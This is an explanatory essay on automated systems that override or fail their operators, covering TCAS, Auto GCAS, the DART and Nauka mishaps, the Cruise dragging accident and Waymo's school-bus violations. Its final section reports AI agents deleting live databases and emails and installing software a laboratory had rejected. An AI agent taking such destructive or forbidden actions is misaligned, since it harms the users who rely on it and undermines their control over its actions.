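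Either source of instructions would probably have prevented the collision if both crews had followed it. With TCAS, the Tupolev would have climbed away from the descending Boeing. With the controller, the Boeing would have stayed at 36,000 feet, and the Tupolev, on the path it actually flew, would have passed about

36,000 − 34,890 ≈ 1,100 feet

below it. The crews needed a rule on which source had priority, and the German investigators found the existing rules incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's manual described the controller's instructions as a main protection against collision and TCAS as an additional aid.

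In 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets standards for air travel, made it explicit that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction to climb or descend even when a controller tells them something else, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must not manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Once a crew reports such an instruction, the controller must stop trying to change that aircraft's flight path until the crew reports that the conflict is over.

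Giving TCAS priority makes sense in this situation because it updates about once a second and coordinates the two aircraft directly, whereas a controller has to speak to each crew in turn and does not know what instructions TCAS has issued. But the protection depends on other people following the same rule. The Boeing's crew did what the later rule would have required, and they died because the other crew did not.

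### What makes an override safe

The danger of an override depends less on its strength than on how narrow, well tested and well understood it is. Auto GCAS commands a far more violent manoeuvre than MCAS did, but it acts for only a few seconds, for one purpose, and then returns control to the pilot. Testers triggered it more than a thousand times before it entered service. Ocho's squadron briefed its pilots on what it does, whereas the Lion Air crew had never heard of MCAS.

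These conditions reduce the risk but don't remove it. The stall protection on Qantas Flight 72 also had a narrow purpose, and pilots knew about it, but testing had missed a gap in its filter. If Auto GCAS acts on wrong information well above the ground, it pulls the aircraft up, which is usually safer than pushing it down. But pulling up could cause a collision if another aircraft is just above, which is one reason the designers gave such high priority to avoiding interference.

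Withholding a good override also leads to deaths. In 2001 an F-16 without the system flew into the ground, killing Major Aaron George, a test pilot, and the photographer Judson Brohmer. A later commander of George's squadron told Thuloweit that an automatic pull-up could have saved them. Lockheed Martin also quotes Tucker Hamilton, the officer who later told the "rogue drone" story, as saying that the F-16 has proved the system saves lives.

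A sceptic can reply that the success of Auto GCAS is weak evidence for giving machines authority over decisions in which the facts or the goal are disputed, because the system solves an unusually well-defined problem. The ground does not move, so engineers can map it in advance. The physics of a pull-up is well known, and no pilot wants to hit the ground, so the system does not have to infer the pilot's intent. A Patriot battery, by contrast, has to identify an object and determine whether it is hostile, and it cannot get that information from a stored map.

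The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took nearly three decades to develop. In the dissertation *Optimal Recovery Trajectories for Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto GCAS)*, Suplisson (2015) attributes much of the difficulty to the small window in which the system must manoeuvre close to the ground. A solution for one aircraft may not suit another. The US Navy is due to install Auto GCAS on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*, but in 2018 Boeing and Airbus told Aviation Today that they had no plans for such a system on airliners in the near future. Civil autopilots generally pull less than 2 g, so they have to start a recovery earlier and are more likely to interfere.

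Small civil aircraft already have a different kind of emergency override, Garmin's Autoland, which can land the aircraft when the pilot cannot. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports only one recorded activation in a real emergency, which was successful. LeClair and colleagues draw on 53 test flights of an experimental system for preventing ground collisions, built around an ordinary commercial autopilot. The system avoided the terrain in re-creations of real accidents and rarely interfered, but the tests exposed critical deficiencies in its software.

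## Two spacecraft that fired their thrusters wrongly: DART in 2005 and Nauka in 2021

A spacecraft's software does different things in each phase of a mission, such as launch, approach, docking and departure. A thruster firing that is routine while a spacecraft flies alone can do damage once it is attached to a station, so the software must detect when one phase ends and the next begins. In 2005 NASA's DART spacecraft missed one of these transitions and ran into the satellite it was approaching. In 2021 the Russian module Nauka fired its thrusters as if it were flying free, three hours after docking with the International Space Station.

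The Mars Polar Lander probably also acted in the wrong phase when it shut down its engines early. Leveson's *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* explains that the lander had to cut its engines within 50 milliseconds of touching down, or it might tip over.

### What DART was meant to do

DART, short for Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology, was meant to find an old military communications satellite called MUBLCOM and manoeuvre close to it without help from the ground during a 24-hour mission. It is unrelated to the later NASA mission of the same name, which struck an asteroid on purpose. According to NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results*, the contractor, Orbital Sciences, had proposed a cost of $47 million. By DART's launch on 15 April 2005, the cost was $110 million.

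The flight plan took DART to points 3 kilometres and then 1 kilometre behind the satellite, followed by closer manoeuvres and holds. Nobody had approved contact with the satellite. But NASA had set only broad requirements and left most design decisions to Orbital. The requirement for avoiding collisions was so loose that engineers could interpret it in several ways, some of which would not work.

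The first eight hours went mostly as planned, although ground staff noticed irregularities in the navigation. DART then began to use far more fuel than expected. It hit MUBLCOM less than 11 hours after launch, having met none of its 14 objectives for the close-range phase.

### A small error that kept coming back

DART's navigation software kept a running estimate of the spacecraft's position and speed and compared it with measurements from the sensors. When the two differed too much, the software discarded its estimate and started again from the measurements of the main GPS receiver. This *reset* should have cured the problem, but on DART it started a cycle:

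1. The estimated and measured positions drifted far enough apart to trigger a reset.
2. The reset loaded a speed from the GPS receiver that was wrong by about 0.6 metres per second.
3. Because of the wrong speed, the estimated position moved away from the measured one again.
4. After about three minutes the difference reached the limit, and the next reset loaded another wrong speed.

The cycle continued throughout the mission. DART steered with continual small thruster firings instead of a few planned corrections, so the false data caused repeated firings.

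The specification required the software to cope with errors of up to 2 metres per second, so an error of 0.6 metres per second should not have mattered. The investigators traced the problem partly to a setting called the *gain*, which determines how much weight the software gives to measurements compared with its own estimate. Engineers had lowered the gain late in development.

A simplified example with invented settings shows why the gain matters. Suppose that the wrong speed adds 0.6 metres each second to the gap between the estimated and measured positions, and that the software then removes a share *k* of the gap. The gap *d* stops growing when the two effects balance:

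0.6 = *k* × *d*, so *d* = 0.6 / *k*.

Suppose also that the software resets when the gap reaches 70 metres. With *k* at 1%, the gap levels off at a tolerable 60 metres and there is no reset. Halving the gain to 0.5% would make the gap level off at 120 metres, so it passes 70 after just under three minutes, and the software resets and starts again, in an endless cycle. DART's real software used speeds as well as positions, but the investigators found the same effect when they reanalysed test data from before the flight. The original, higher gain would have broken the cycle.

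A separate error made the fuel shortage look worse than it was. The software overestimated how fast DART was using its fuel, and registered the tank as being at its lower limit when about 30% of the fuel was left. The remaining fuel would have lasted only a few more minutes, which was not enough to complete the mission.

### The missed switch to close-range sensing

For the final approach, DART had a sensor that bounced laser light off targets on MUBLCOM. Between 500 and 200 metres from the satellite, the sensor was meant to measure only its direction. Closer than that, it could also measure distance, but the software switched on distance measurement only if DART flew through an imaginary sphere 200 metres behind the satellite. The sphere had a radius of 6.3 metres, and DART missed it by less than 2 metres.

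DART therefore continued with an accurate estimate of the satellite's direction but a badly wrong estimate of its distance. This was particularly dangerous because the laser sensor kept the satellite in what NASA calls the "cross hairs" of the guidance system. If the direction had been as inaccurate as the distance, DART might well have drifted past.

Making the sphere larger would have helped on this flight, but the software would still have made a vital sensor depend on the navigation data that the sensor was meant to improve. By the time of the collision, the error in the computed distance was about ten times the width of the sphere.

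### Why collision avoidance did not help

DART had a collision-avoidance function, and it did activate, 1 minute and 23 seconds before the impact. If DART was already closing at the 1.5 metres per second at which it hit the satellite, it was then still about

83 × 1.5 ≈ 125 metres

away. But the function used the same navigation data as the guidance system. At the moment of impact, those data put DART 130 metres from MUBLCOM and moving away from it at 0.3 metres per second. The function was responding to a wrong picture of the world, and nothing on board could correct it. The Patriot posts that agreed about a missile in 2003 had a similar weakness. The investigators recommended that future spacecraft of this kind carry a collision sensor completely independent of their main navigation sensors.

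Ground staff could see that DART was using too much fuel and knew that the mission would probably end early. They could not intervene because the spacecraft had no way to receive commands, a choice its developers thought suited a demonstration of autonomy. In Wiener's case, by contrast, a person can stop the machine but does not know that he should. DART's controllers learned of the collision only later.

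Almost four minutes after the impact, DART detected that its fuel was low and began its planned departure, which it completed without error. The impact had pushed MUBLCOM into a higher orbit but apparently caused no serious damage, and MUBLCOM worked again after an automatic restart, so the main loss was DART's mission.

### Rejected advice and missing tests

Scott Croomes, the NASA engineer who led the investigation, told reporters that the outcome could have been different if DART's designers had "heeded the advice of their paid experts". *A Wealth of Errors Led to DART Spacecraft's Failure, Chief Investigator Says* (Malik, 2006) also quotes him as saying there was no single cause. NASA's summary attributes the design team's rejection of expert advice to their lack of training and experience. The team thought the recommended changes were too risky. The summary does not specify what the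 advice was, and NASA withheld the full 70-page report under arms-export rules, so outsiders cannot judge how reasonable the refusal was.

The speed error in DART's GPS receiver was a known bug, but the team never installed the available fix. Most of the team believed that the navigation software did not use the receiver's speed measurement. This was true until someone changed the reset logic, and the change was poorly documented. The people who simulated the receiver therefore saw no need to include the error, and their model measured speed perfectly. DART could pass its simulated flights because they left out the fault that would start the cycle.

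The gain change had a similar history. After finishing most tests with the real hardware, engineers found that one of the simulation models was missing a unit conversion. Correcting it changed the simulated results, so they lowered the gain to improve the expected performance. The launch was close, and they did not adequately test the new setting with the flight hardware and software. The investigators blamed pressure to keep the launch date.

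They also criticised the fault analysis, which had considered navigation components that stopped working but not ones that kept working badly. They wanted future analyses to include these partial faults. Leveson is more sceptical of the method, arguing that engineers developed it for hardware that wears out and that it is not very effective against design errors, the only kind software has. DART partly supports her argument, because an analyst who had considered a slightly inaccurate receiver would still have needed to know that the reset logic used the receiver's speed measurement to foresee the failure.

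NASA had staff overseeing the contractor's work, but project managers had decided that examining raw test data was not part of their job. DART had begun as a low-cost, risky experiment, for which light supervision may have been reasonable. By 2005 it was the first flight demonstration for NASA's new exploration programme, but the safeguards had not been strengthened to match.

### Nauka fires its thrusters while docked

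Nauka, a Russian laboratory module that weighs about 20 tonnes, docked with the International Space Station on 29 July 2021 after an eight-day flight on which its main engines at first did not work, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Nauka Docks, But Bizarre Engine Firings Delay OFT-2 Launch* (2021). Two cosmonauts were preparing to open the hatch to the module when its thrusters started firing in a direction that would pull it away from the station, which had seven people on board.

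Firing a visiting module's thrusters without preparation can damage a station of this size. The station's solar arrays and radiators are large and light, and controllers have to put the station into particular configurations before thrusters fire. Odyssey (2021), a contractor with two engineers in Houston's mission control that day, mentions this precaution in its account of the event.

The table gives the sequence in US Eastern time. The two approximate times are calculated from statements by Zebulon Scoville, the NASA flight director in charge, and from Odyssey's account.

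| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:29 am | Nauka docks |
| 12:34 pm | Its thrusters begin to fire |
| 12:42 pm | The station loses control of its orientation |
| About 12:50–12:55 pm | Nauka's thrusters stop |
| 1:29 pm | Controllers regain control |
| About 1:45 pm | The next pass over Russia gives the first chance to send Nauka a command |

Scoville had just taken over the shift from a colleague. He told The New York Times, in an interview that the NZ Herald reprinted, that two warning messages appeared and he first wondered whether they were false. Then he saw ice and thruster firings on the video monitors.

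Four heavy gyroscopes normally hold the station steady, but Nauka's thrusters overpowered them. Nauka could receive a command to stop only from a ground station in Russia, because the space station had no command link to it yet. Controllers therefore had to push back with other thrusters, first those on the Russian module Zvezda and then those on a docked Progress cargo ship. Because Nauka stuck out from the station, its thrusters had more leverage than Zvezda's.

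Accounts differ on how the counter-firing began. Bartels (2021), in *Russia's Nauka module briefly tilts space station with unplanned thruster fire*, reported that the station detected the rotation and automatically commanded Zvezda to fire. Astronomy's *International Space Station saved from out-of-control spin* (2021) describes a handover from Houston to Moscow, which then used Zvezda. Odyssey credits its engineers with leading the reconfiguration that made this possible. NASA's station manager, Joel Montalbano, confirmed that afternoon that automated systems detected the change first. But people in the control rooms probably did more in the response than Bartels's description suggests, and they certainly chose to bring in the Progress ship.

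The rotation pointed the station's antennas the wrong way, and the station lost contact with the ground twice, once for four minutes and once for seven. Scoville declared his first spacecraft emergency in seven years as a flight director, which gave him the use of more antennas. Controllers locked the solar arrays by remote command, and the astronauts secured the radiators. The station turned at up to 0.56° per second, or one full turn in just under 11 minutes. It turned backwards about one and a half times, stopped upside down, and then made a half-turn forwards to its normal orientation.

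### What stopped the thrusters

According to several accounts, including Astronomy's and Smithsonian Magazine's *What's Going On With Russia's Space Program?*, Nauka ran out of propellant. The Register's *Russia says software malfunction caused Nauka module to unexpectedly fire thrusters* (2021) instead mentions commands to Nauka to shut off the thrusters and prevent them from firing again.

It is very unlikely that a command from the ground ended the firing, which lasted about 15 minutes according to Scoville and about 20 according to Odyssey. When the emergency began, the next pass over Russia was some 70 minutes away. Bartels reports that Russian controllers sent a command during a pass to prevent another firing, but the station had already regained its position by then. The Register probably refers to that command.

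The best explanation for why Nauka's thrusters stopped is that the module ran out of propellant, though this is not certain. Scoville told The New York Times that he did not know why they had stopped, and the software could have ended the manoeuvre by itself. If the propellant did run out, an earlier programming error may have shortened the emergency. Smithsonian Magazine reports that the error, which occurred during Nauka's journey, had wasted so much fuel that controllers had only one attempt at docking.

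No one could switch Nauka off, so controllers limited the effect of its thrusters. After the firing ended, they spent more than half of the 47-minute incident returning the station to its normal orientation.

### From 45 degrees to 540

On the day of the accident, NASA officials told reporters that the station had tilted by 45°. Litvinova (2021), in *Russia blames space station lab incident on software failure*, reports that NASA also denied the station had ever been spinning. Scoville contradicted this on Twitter the next day and told The New York Times that the station had rotated about 540°. NASA published the same figure on 3 August. In the correction, quoted in SpacePolicyOnline's *Russia Blames Software Error For Nauka Misfire That Changed ISS Attitude* (2021), NASA explained that the station had tilted 45° while Nauka was still firing and controllers were discussing the loss of control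 with the crew.

The first figure was a real measurement from early in the episode, and Scoville confirms that it was the attitude officer's first report. But officials repeated it to the press after the episode was over, as if it were the total. The correction came five days after the event and one day after Scoville's interview appeared. This doesn't show that NASA meant to mislead anyone, since controllers had more urgent work that day than calculating the total rotation. But an operator's first account of such an event can be wrong by a factor of 12 even when its data are good.

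NASA did not revise its other claim, made in *Space Station Stable After Earlier Unplanned MLM Thruster Firing* (2021), that the crew "was never and is not in any danger". Scoville agreed in his interview, but on Twitter he pointed out that people who live on an experimental space station are always in some danger, and added that this day had "a little more danger" than usual. He was also relieved to see the solar arrays and radiators still attached.

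The crew noticed almost no motion, and they could have left in the docked Soyuz and Crew Dragon if necessary. The risk was mainly to the station's structure. Sergei Krikalev, who directed crewed programmes at the Russian space agency Roscosmos, said on 4 August that there appeared to be no damage, but that engineers would have to study how much the firing had stressed the station. He called it "a rather delicate structure", according to an Associated Press report carried by Courthouse News. On the first afternoon, before that study had begun, no one could support the claim that the crew were "never in any danger". It is fairer to say that they faced a small additional risk and came to no harm.

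### What Roscosmos explained

Roscosmos officials gave three explanations within a week. On 30 July Vladimir Solovyov, the flight director of the Russian segment, blamed a brief software failure that made the module carry out a command to turn on its engines and withdraw. Later that day the agency's head, Dmitry Rogozin, suggested in a radio interview that people had relaxed in the "euphoria" after docking. He said an operator may not have taken into account that the module's control system would keep adjusting its position. Krikalev said the control system had operated as if Nauka had not yet docked.

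These explanations can all be true. Either the module had to register that it had docked or an operator had to disable its thrusters, and apparently neither happened. Krikalev's version is the most informative because it accounts for the withdrawal command, which is sensible when a module is still approaching a station but dangerous once it is attached.

None of the three officials explained why the control system lacked this information, who was supposed to disable the thrusters, or why they fired three hours after docking instead of immediately. The following month, Smithsonian Magazine described Roscosmos as mostly silent about the mishaps, which left independent researchers to work out what had happened. NASA also kept its full DART report secret, but its summary is detailed enough to follow the fault step by step, while the Russian statements identify the wrong assumption without explaining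 how it arose.

The docking plan had a weakness, whatever the software fault was. For several hours Nauka was firmly attached to the station with working thrusters, but nobody on board or in Houston could command it, and Moscow could do so only during passes over Russia. Blocking the thrusters from the moment of docking would have protected the station during those hours. However, a module that fails to latch properly may need its thrusters to back away. That is a reason to allow the block to be released, but only by a deliberate command and not by software that may be wrong about the phase of the mission.

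### An autonomous boat under tow

A US Navy test in 2025 went wrong in a similar way. On 23 June, a support boat was towing an unmanned boat out of Channel Islands Harbor in California when the unmanned boat's engine came on. The unmanned boat accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. He was rescued and declined medical attention. A Navy spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the unmanned boat had received an "inadvertent command", but would not say whether a person or a malfunction had sent it (*Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*). Reuters confirmed the accident with four people familiar with it, and one anonymous source told Reuters that software failures and human error had both contributed (reprinted in Dawn's *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China*, 2025).

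Katrina Manson gives a fuller explanation in her book *Project Maven*, which Isegoria's 2026 blog post *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled until the boats were* quotes at length. According to Manson, the boat's autonomy software was supposed to stay off until the boat was well out to sea, but an operator on the dock accidentally disabled the lock that kept it off. Once active, the software had to keep the boat 80 metres away from every other object. This rule is reasonable at sea, but a boat on a tow rope can't follow it. The captain had no way to take control. Manson writes that the boats were later given a physical button to block accidental commands and a prominent display of their current mode.

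## Driverless cars: the Cruise pedestrian accident and Waymo's school-bus violations

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). It pulled over because a driverless car is usually safer at the side of the road than in the middle of it after a collision. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), has since left the business. Cars run by Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, later broke a much simpler rule many times by driving past stopped school buses.

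### Who sets a driverless car's limits

In California, a company must obey traffic law and have a permit from the state Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to run cars with nobody at the wheel. It needs another permit from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to charge for rides. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a federal agency, regulates the vehicles and investigates defects. Each car has an *operational design domain*, the roads, speeds, weather and hours in which it may drive itself.

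For most problems, the car's fallback is to reach what the industry calls a *minimal risk condition*. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Philip Koopman (2024), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, points out that the name overstates how safe this condition has to be. The industry standard requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, which need not be the safest thing the car could do.

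Cruise's cars had several versions of this fallback. A car made an emergency stop and stayed there after a serious collision, but moved to the outermost lane, away from traffic, after a less serious one. The software chose between these responses by estimating what the car had hit and which side had taken the impact. Cruise had good reason to want its cars out of the way, because stranded robotaxis had blocked streets and obstructed emergency crews in San Francisco, and the city had objected strongly.

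### Two impacts in three seconds

Cruise commissioned two reports on the accident. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what the company had told regulators, and the engineering firm Exponent examined the car. Cruise (2024) filed both with the CPUC, but parts of the engineering analysis are blacked out.

The Cruise car, which had no passengers, was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. When the light changed, both cars accelerated towards a crosswalk on the far side of the junction, and a woman stepped into it against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her without braking, and its driver later fled. The table counts time from the moment the Cruise car touched her.

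| Seconds | Event | Speed of the Cruise car |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car's software orders braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her | 18.6 mph |
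| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her | slowing |
| 1.78 | It stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It begins to pull over | up to 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 | It stops for good | 0 |

Koopman thinks the car may have broken the law before anyone was hurt. California requires a driver approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down "or take any other action" needed to protect the person. The Cruise car more than doubled its speed while the woman was in its lane, because its software predicted, correctly, that she would be gone when it arrived. Speeding up left less time to react if the prediction had been wrong. However, Cruise could base a defence on the "any other action" wording, and the police cited only the Nissan's driver and the woman.

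Could the car have avoided hitting her? Exponent calculated that it had to start braking at least 0.78 seconds before contact, which was the moment she landed in its lane. It therefore had to react with no delay at all, or else respond when the Nissan hit her, which would have given it another

2.9 − 0.78 ≈ 2.1 seconds.

The car had been tracking both the woman and the Nissan, and the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision. But the software checked only whether either would enter the car's path, not whether they would hit each other. Exponent concluded that the second impact might have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted to the first. This is hard to reconcile with the firm's own figures, since 2.1 seconds is a long time for a computer. Exponent is more convincing about human drivers, who typically need two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at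 night, so only the quickest would have braked in time.

### How the car misread the collision

The car's collision software detected the impact and used the woman's last known position to work out which part of the car had hit her. By then she was lying so close to the bumper that the laser sensors the software relied on could detect only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact, for which it was programmed to move the car to the outermost lane.

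The car was already in the outermost lane, but its digital map mislabeled the edge of that lane, so the software did not classify the spot as a suitable place to stop. The car stood still for about a twentieth of a second, then drove on.

Exponent calls the first error the root cause of this movement and the second a contributing factor, but by its own account neither would have caused the movement alone. If the software had recognised a frontal collision, it would have triggered an emergency stop, and if the map had been correct, the car would already have satisfied the rule for a side collision.

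The car pulled over after the collision because its software had the woman's position wrong. The software had stopped identifying her as a person shortly before the impact, but better pedestrian recognition would not have prevented the pull-over, because after a collision the software treated everything other than a vehicle as a possible person.

A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but did not identify them. One wheel began to spin because her body resisted the car's motion, and the mismatch in the wheels' rotation grew until the software diagnosed a fault in the car and stopped it. According to the law firm, the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet. It came to rest with a tyre on her leg.

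No human could have intervened in time. Cruise's remote assistants in Arizona connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. According to notes Cruise took later, one of them had seen the woman thrown onto the bonnet and could hear the bumps. Quinn Emanuel could not interview these contractors to check the notes. If the notes are accurate, the car was connected to someone who knew it should stay where it was, but it was not designed to wait for that person.

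### Why a sound fallback did harm

Pulling over protects passengers and other drivers from a second crash. Whether it is the safest action depends on what the car has hit, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that a car standing in its lane for 30 seconds, while a remote assistant looks at the cameras, has a 1 in 20,000 chance of being involved in another crash that injures someone. After a scrape with another vehicle, the chance that a person is trapped underneath may be one in a million, so the car should move at once. After it has hit a pedestrian, that chance may be 1 in 20. Moving immediately is then

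(1/20) / (1/20,000) = 1,000

times as likely to injure someone as waiting. If scrapes are common and pedestrian collisions very rare, an immediate pull-over can look like the better policy on average and still be a terrible one for the person under the car.

The fallback also depended on the tracking data that had just failed, the same weakness as in DART's collision avoidance.

Koopman proposes that after a collision, a car should not move until the position of every vulnerable road user is known, including anyone who might be under the car. This resembles the "do no harm" rule of the F-16's ground-collision system. Cars that wait will sometimes block traffic, which Cruise was already under pressure for, but Koopman thinks a brief wait is justified.

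In its recall filing of 2 November 2023, Cruise described the defect as a car pulling over when this "is not the desired post-collision response". The recall covered 950 vehicles, and Cruise said its software update would have kept the car still after the collision on 2 October.

### What Cruise told the authorities

The first news stories blamed the Cruise car and did not mention the Nissan. Cruise's managers spent the night trying to correct them, and showed reporters a video that ended about when their car reached the woman. At 3:45 am a Cruise engineer posted a message saying that the car had moved with her beneath it. More than 100 employees knew this before the company met officials later that day. The company planned to play the full video and let it "speak for itself", without mentioning the dragging unless someone asked.

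| Authority | What happened on 3 October | When it had the full account |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco's police, fire and transport agencies | They saw the full video and discussed the dragging | 3 October |
| NHTSA | Cruise did not mention the dragging in the meeting but sent the full video within hours | 3 October on video, 2 November in a written report |
| California DMV | Cruise did not mention the dragging, and the two sides dispute what the video showed | 13 October |
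| CPUC | Cruise did not mention the dragging in a phone call | 19 October |

In its suspension order, the California DMV (2023) said that the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the second movement from another agency. Cruise replied that it had shared the full video, according to Axios' *California suspends Cruise driverless vehicles in San Francisco* (2023). Quinn Emanuel thought Cruise had probably played the full video, or tried to, but that a poor internet connection had kept officials from seeing it properly. A forensic search could not determine which video Cruise had played. The firm considered the question irrelevant because Cruise should have explained the dragging in words.

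The written reports to NHTSA are a clearer case, because a bad connection can't explain what they left out. Cruise had to file one report after a day and another after ten days, and neither mentioned the dragging. A paralegal drafted and filed them with little supervision. But Koopman notes that a senior company lawyer and the head of communications had approved a draft of the first account that also omitted the dragging.

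Quinn Emanuel found no proof that anyone at Cruise had meant to mislead regulators, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude. But ten months later, the Justice Department announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that the company would resolve a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. Cruise's admission against its own interest is stronger evidence than a finding by a firm it had hired, although companies sometimes accept such terms to avoid a trial. Smith (2024) observed that Quinn Emanuel was working for both Cruise and GM, and that its report does not discuss GM's internal deliberations. The firm did not interview any of the regulators.

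### The end of Cruise's robotaxis

On 24 October 2023 the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars with immediate effect. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) justifies the suspension on the grounds that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver. Within days it paused driverless operations across the United States.

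Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned, and the company dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24% of its staff (Axios, *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident*, 2024). In January 2024 Cruise offered to pay California $75,000 to settle the CPUC's complaint. In September NHTSA fined it $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports (Chapman, *GM's Cruise hit with fine and consent order for crash*, 2024). Cruise amended four reports as part of that settlement, according to NHTSA's consent order. In November it agreed to a federal criminal fine of $500,000 under an agreement that defers prosecution for three years (Claims Journal, 2024). The following month GM announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

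### Harm by the car and harm by the disclosure

The Nissan caused the woman's first injuries. The Cruise car added to them by hitting her, running over her and dragging her. The dragging was the most clearly avoidable. Exponent accepted that an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without checking.

Cruise's poor disclosure the day after the accident made it harder for regulators to judge whether other people were at risk. For three weeks, Cruise kept running driverless cars that could respond to a collision in the same way. The danger on any one trip was small, because the accident required an unusual series of events, but Cruise had decided on its own that this danger was acceptable. Vogt justified keeping the fleet on the road by calling the accident an "extremely rare event".

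Koopman argues that Cruise had to shut down its operations mainly because of how it handled the accident, rather than the accident itself. Quinn Emanuel similarly called the suspension a self-inflicted wound. The federal penalties support this view, since both were for false or incomplete reports rather than for the dragging. But the DMV listed the car's behaviour as a separate ground for suspension, writing in its order that Cruise's vehicles may be unable to respond safely when a pedestrian is involved. Cruise might therefore have lost its permit even if it had been candid, though it would have had a better chance of getting it back. GM also had commercial reasons for closing the business a year later, which makes it even harder to tell how much of the loss came from how Cruise disclosed the accident.

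### Waymo and the school buses

The Cruise accident depended on a combination of a hit-and-run driver, a hidden pedestrian and a faulty map, whereas Waymo's violations occurred in a situation that arises every school day. Drivers in the United States must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing the road.

In September 2025, a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around the front of a stopped school bus. Waymo said the bus was partly blocking the driveway the car was leaving, so the bus's lights and stop sign were out of the car's view. NHTSA opened an investigation in October.

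The school district in Austin, Texas, which has cameras on its buses, found a longer series of violations. By 20 November it had counted 19 since the school year began in August. Five were in November, after Waymo had told the district that it had updated its software. In one case, a pupil who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to stop driving at the times when buses pick up and drop off children, but Waymo declined.

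In December Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars for a software update that did not require taking them off the road. Waymo said it had already installed the update by 17 November. The district continued to record violations, and had counted more than 20 by the time the National Transportation Safety Board opened its own investigation in January 2026. None of the Austin cases reported by then had injured anyone.

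The limit here was clear and set by a law that every human driver has to learn. The violations after the update suggest that Waymo had corrected the software for some encounters with buses but not for all of them. A successful correction improves every car in the fleet, whereas a fine teaches only the driver who receives it. Until the fault is corrected, however, every car with the same software may repeat the mistake. The district's proposal to keep the cars off the road at certain hours would have reduced the service, but it would have protected children at those times whatever the fault was.

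Twenty violations are too many to dismiss as a freak event, but the count alone does not give a rate. If the cars met 2,000 stopped buses in that time, they passed 1% of them illegally, and if they met 20,000, they passed 0.1% illegally. Comparing Waymo with human drivers would require both rates.

### Rare deviations and overall safety

Cruise's record was too short to support Vogt's argument that one accident should be weighed against a fleet's whole record, though the argument is reasonable in principle. The company said this was its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. One such injury in five million miles is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 900,000 miles to one in 200 million, so the fleet could have been dangerous or very safe.

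Waymo has driven much further than Cruise. In a paper published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, Kusano and colleagues compared 56.7 million miles of its driverless travel with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse, and 92% fewer that injured a pedestrian. The researchers worked for Waymo, so the comparison is not independent. The insurer Swiss Re instead compared liability claims, over 25.3 million miles, and found 88% fewer for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. An insurer has its own reasons to get such figures right, but Waymo staff co-authored that study too.

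These differences are large enough that a moderate bias would not erase them. But the figures for human drivers are estimates, because people leave many minor crashes unreported and researchers have to adjust for this and for the streets where the robotaxis drive. The results apply only to Waymo's cars, in the places and conditions where Waymo chose to run them, so they can't be used to judge how safe Cruise's cars were.

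Deaths are a harder test because they are so rare. Americans die on the roads at a rate of roughly 1.26 per 100 million miles travelled. At that rate, 56.7 million miles would produce about

56.7 × 1.26 / 100 ≈ 0.7 deaths,

and a fleet no safer than the average driver would have about an even chance of causing none at all. City streets differ from the national average, but a better local figure would not make the sample much more informative.

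Crash statistics also leave out violations that hurt nobody, so the Waymo fleet's injury rate could stay excellent even if its cars illegally passed stopped school buses every week. That rate is a good reason not to take all the cars off the road over these violations, but a weak reason to let them drive near school buses before the software reliably stops for them.

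## AI agents that damaged their own users' systems, 2025 and 2026

People using AI agents often set limits just by typing a sentence, whereas Waymo's engineers can rewrite software to change how their cars respond to a school bus. Between July 2025 and April 2026, agents deleted two companies' live databases and hundreds of a researcher's emails, and installed software that a university laboratory had decided against. By some accounts, they also caused an outage at Amazon. Each time, the main victim was the person or organisation using the agent.

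### Instructions and enforced permissions

Boeing's engineers wrote the limits on MCAS into its code, but an AI agent has no fixed program for its task. A language model receives a text containing the user's request, any standing rules, the conversation so far and the results of earlier actions. It then generates the next action, often a computer command. A surrounding program runs the command, adds the result to the text and passes it back to the model.

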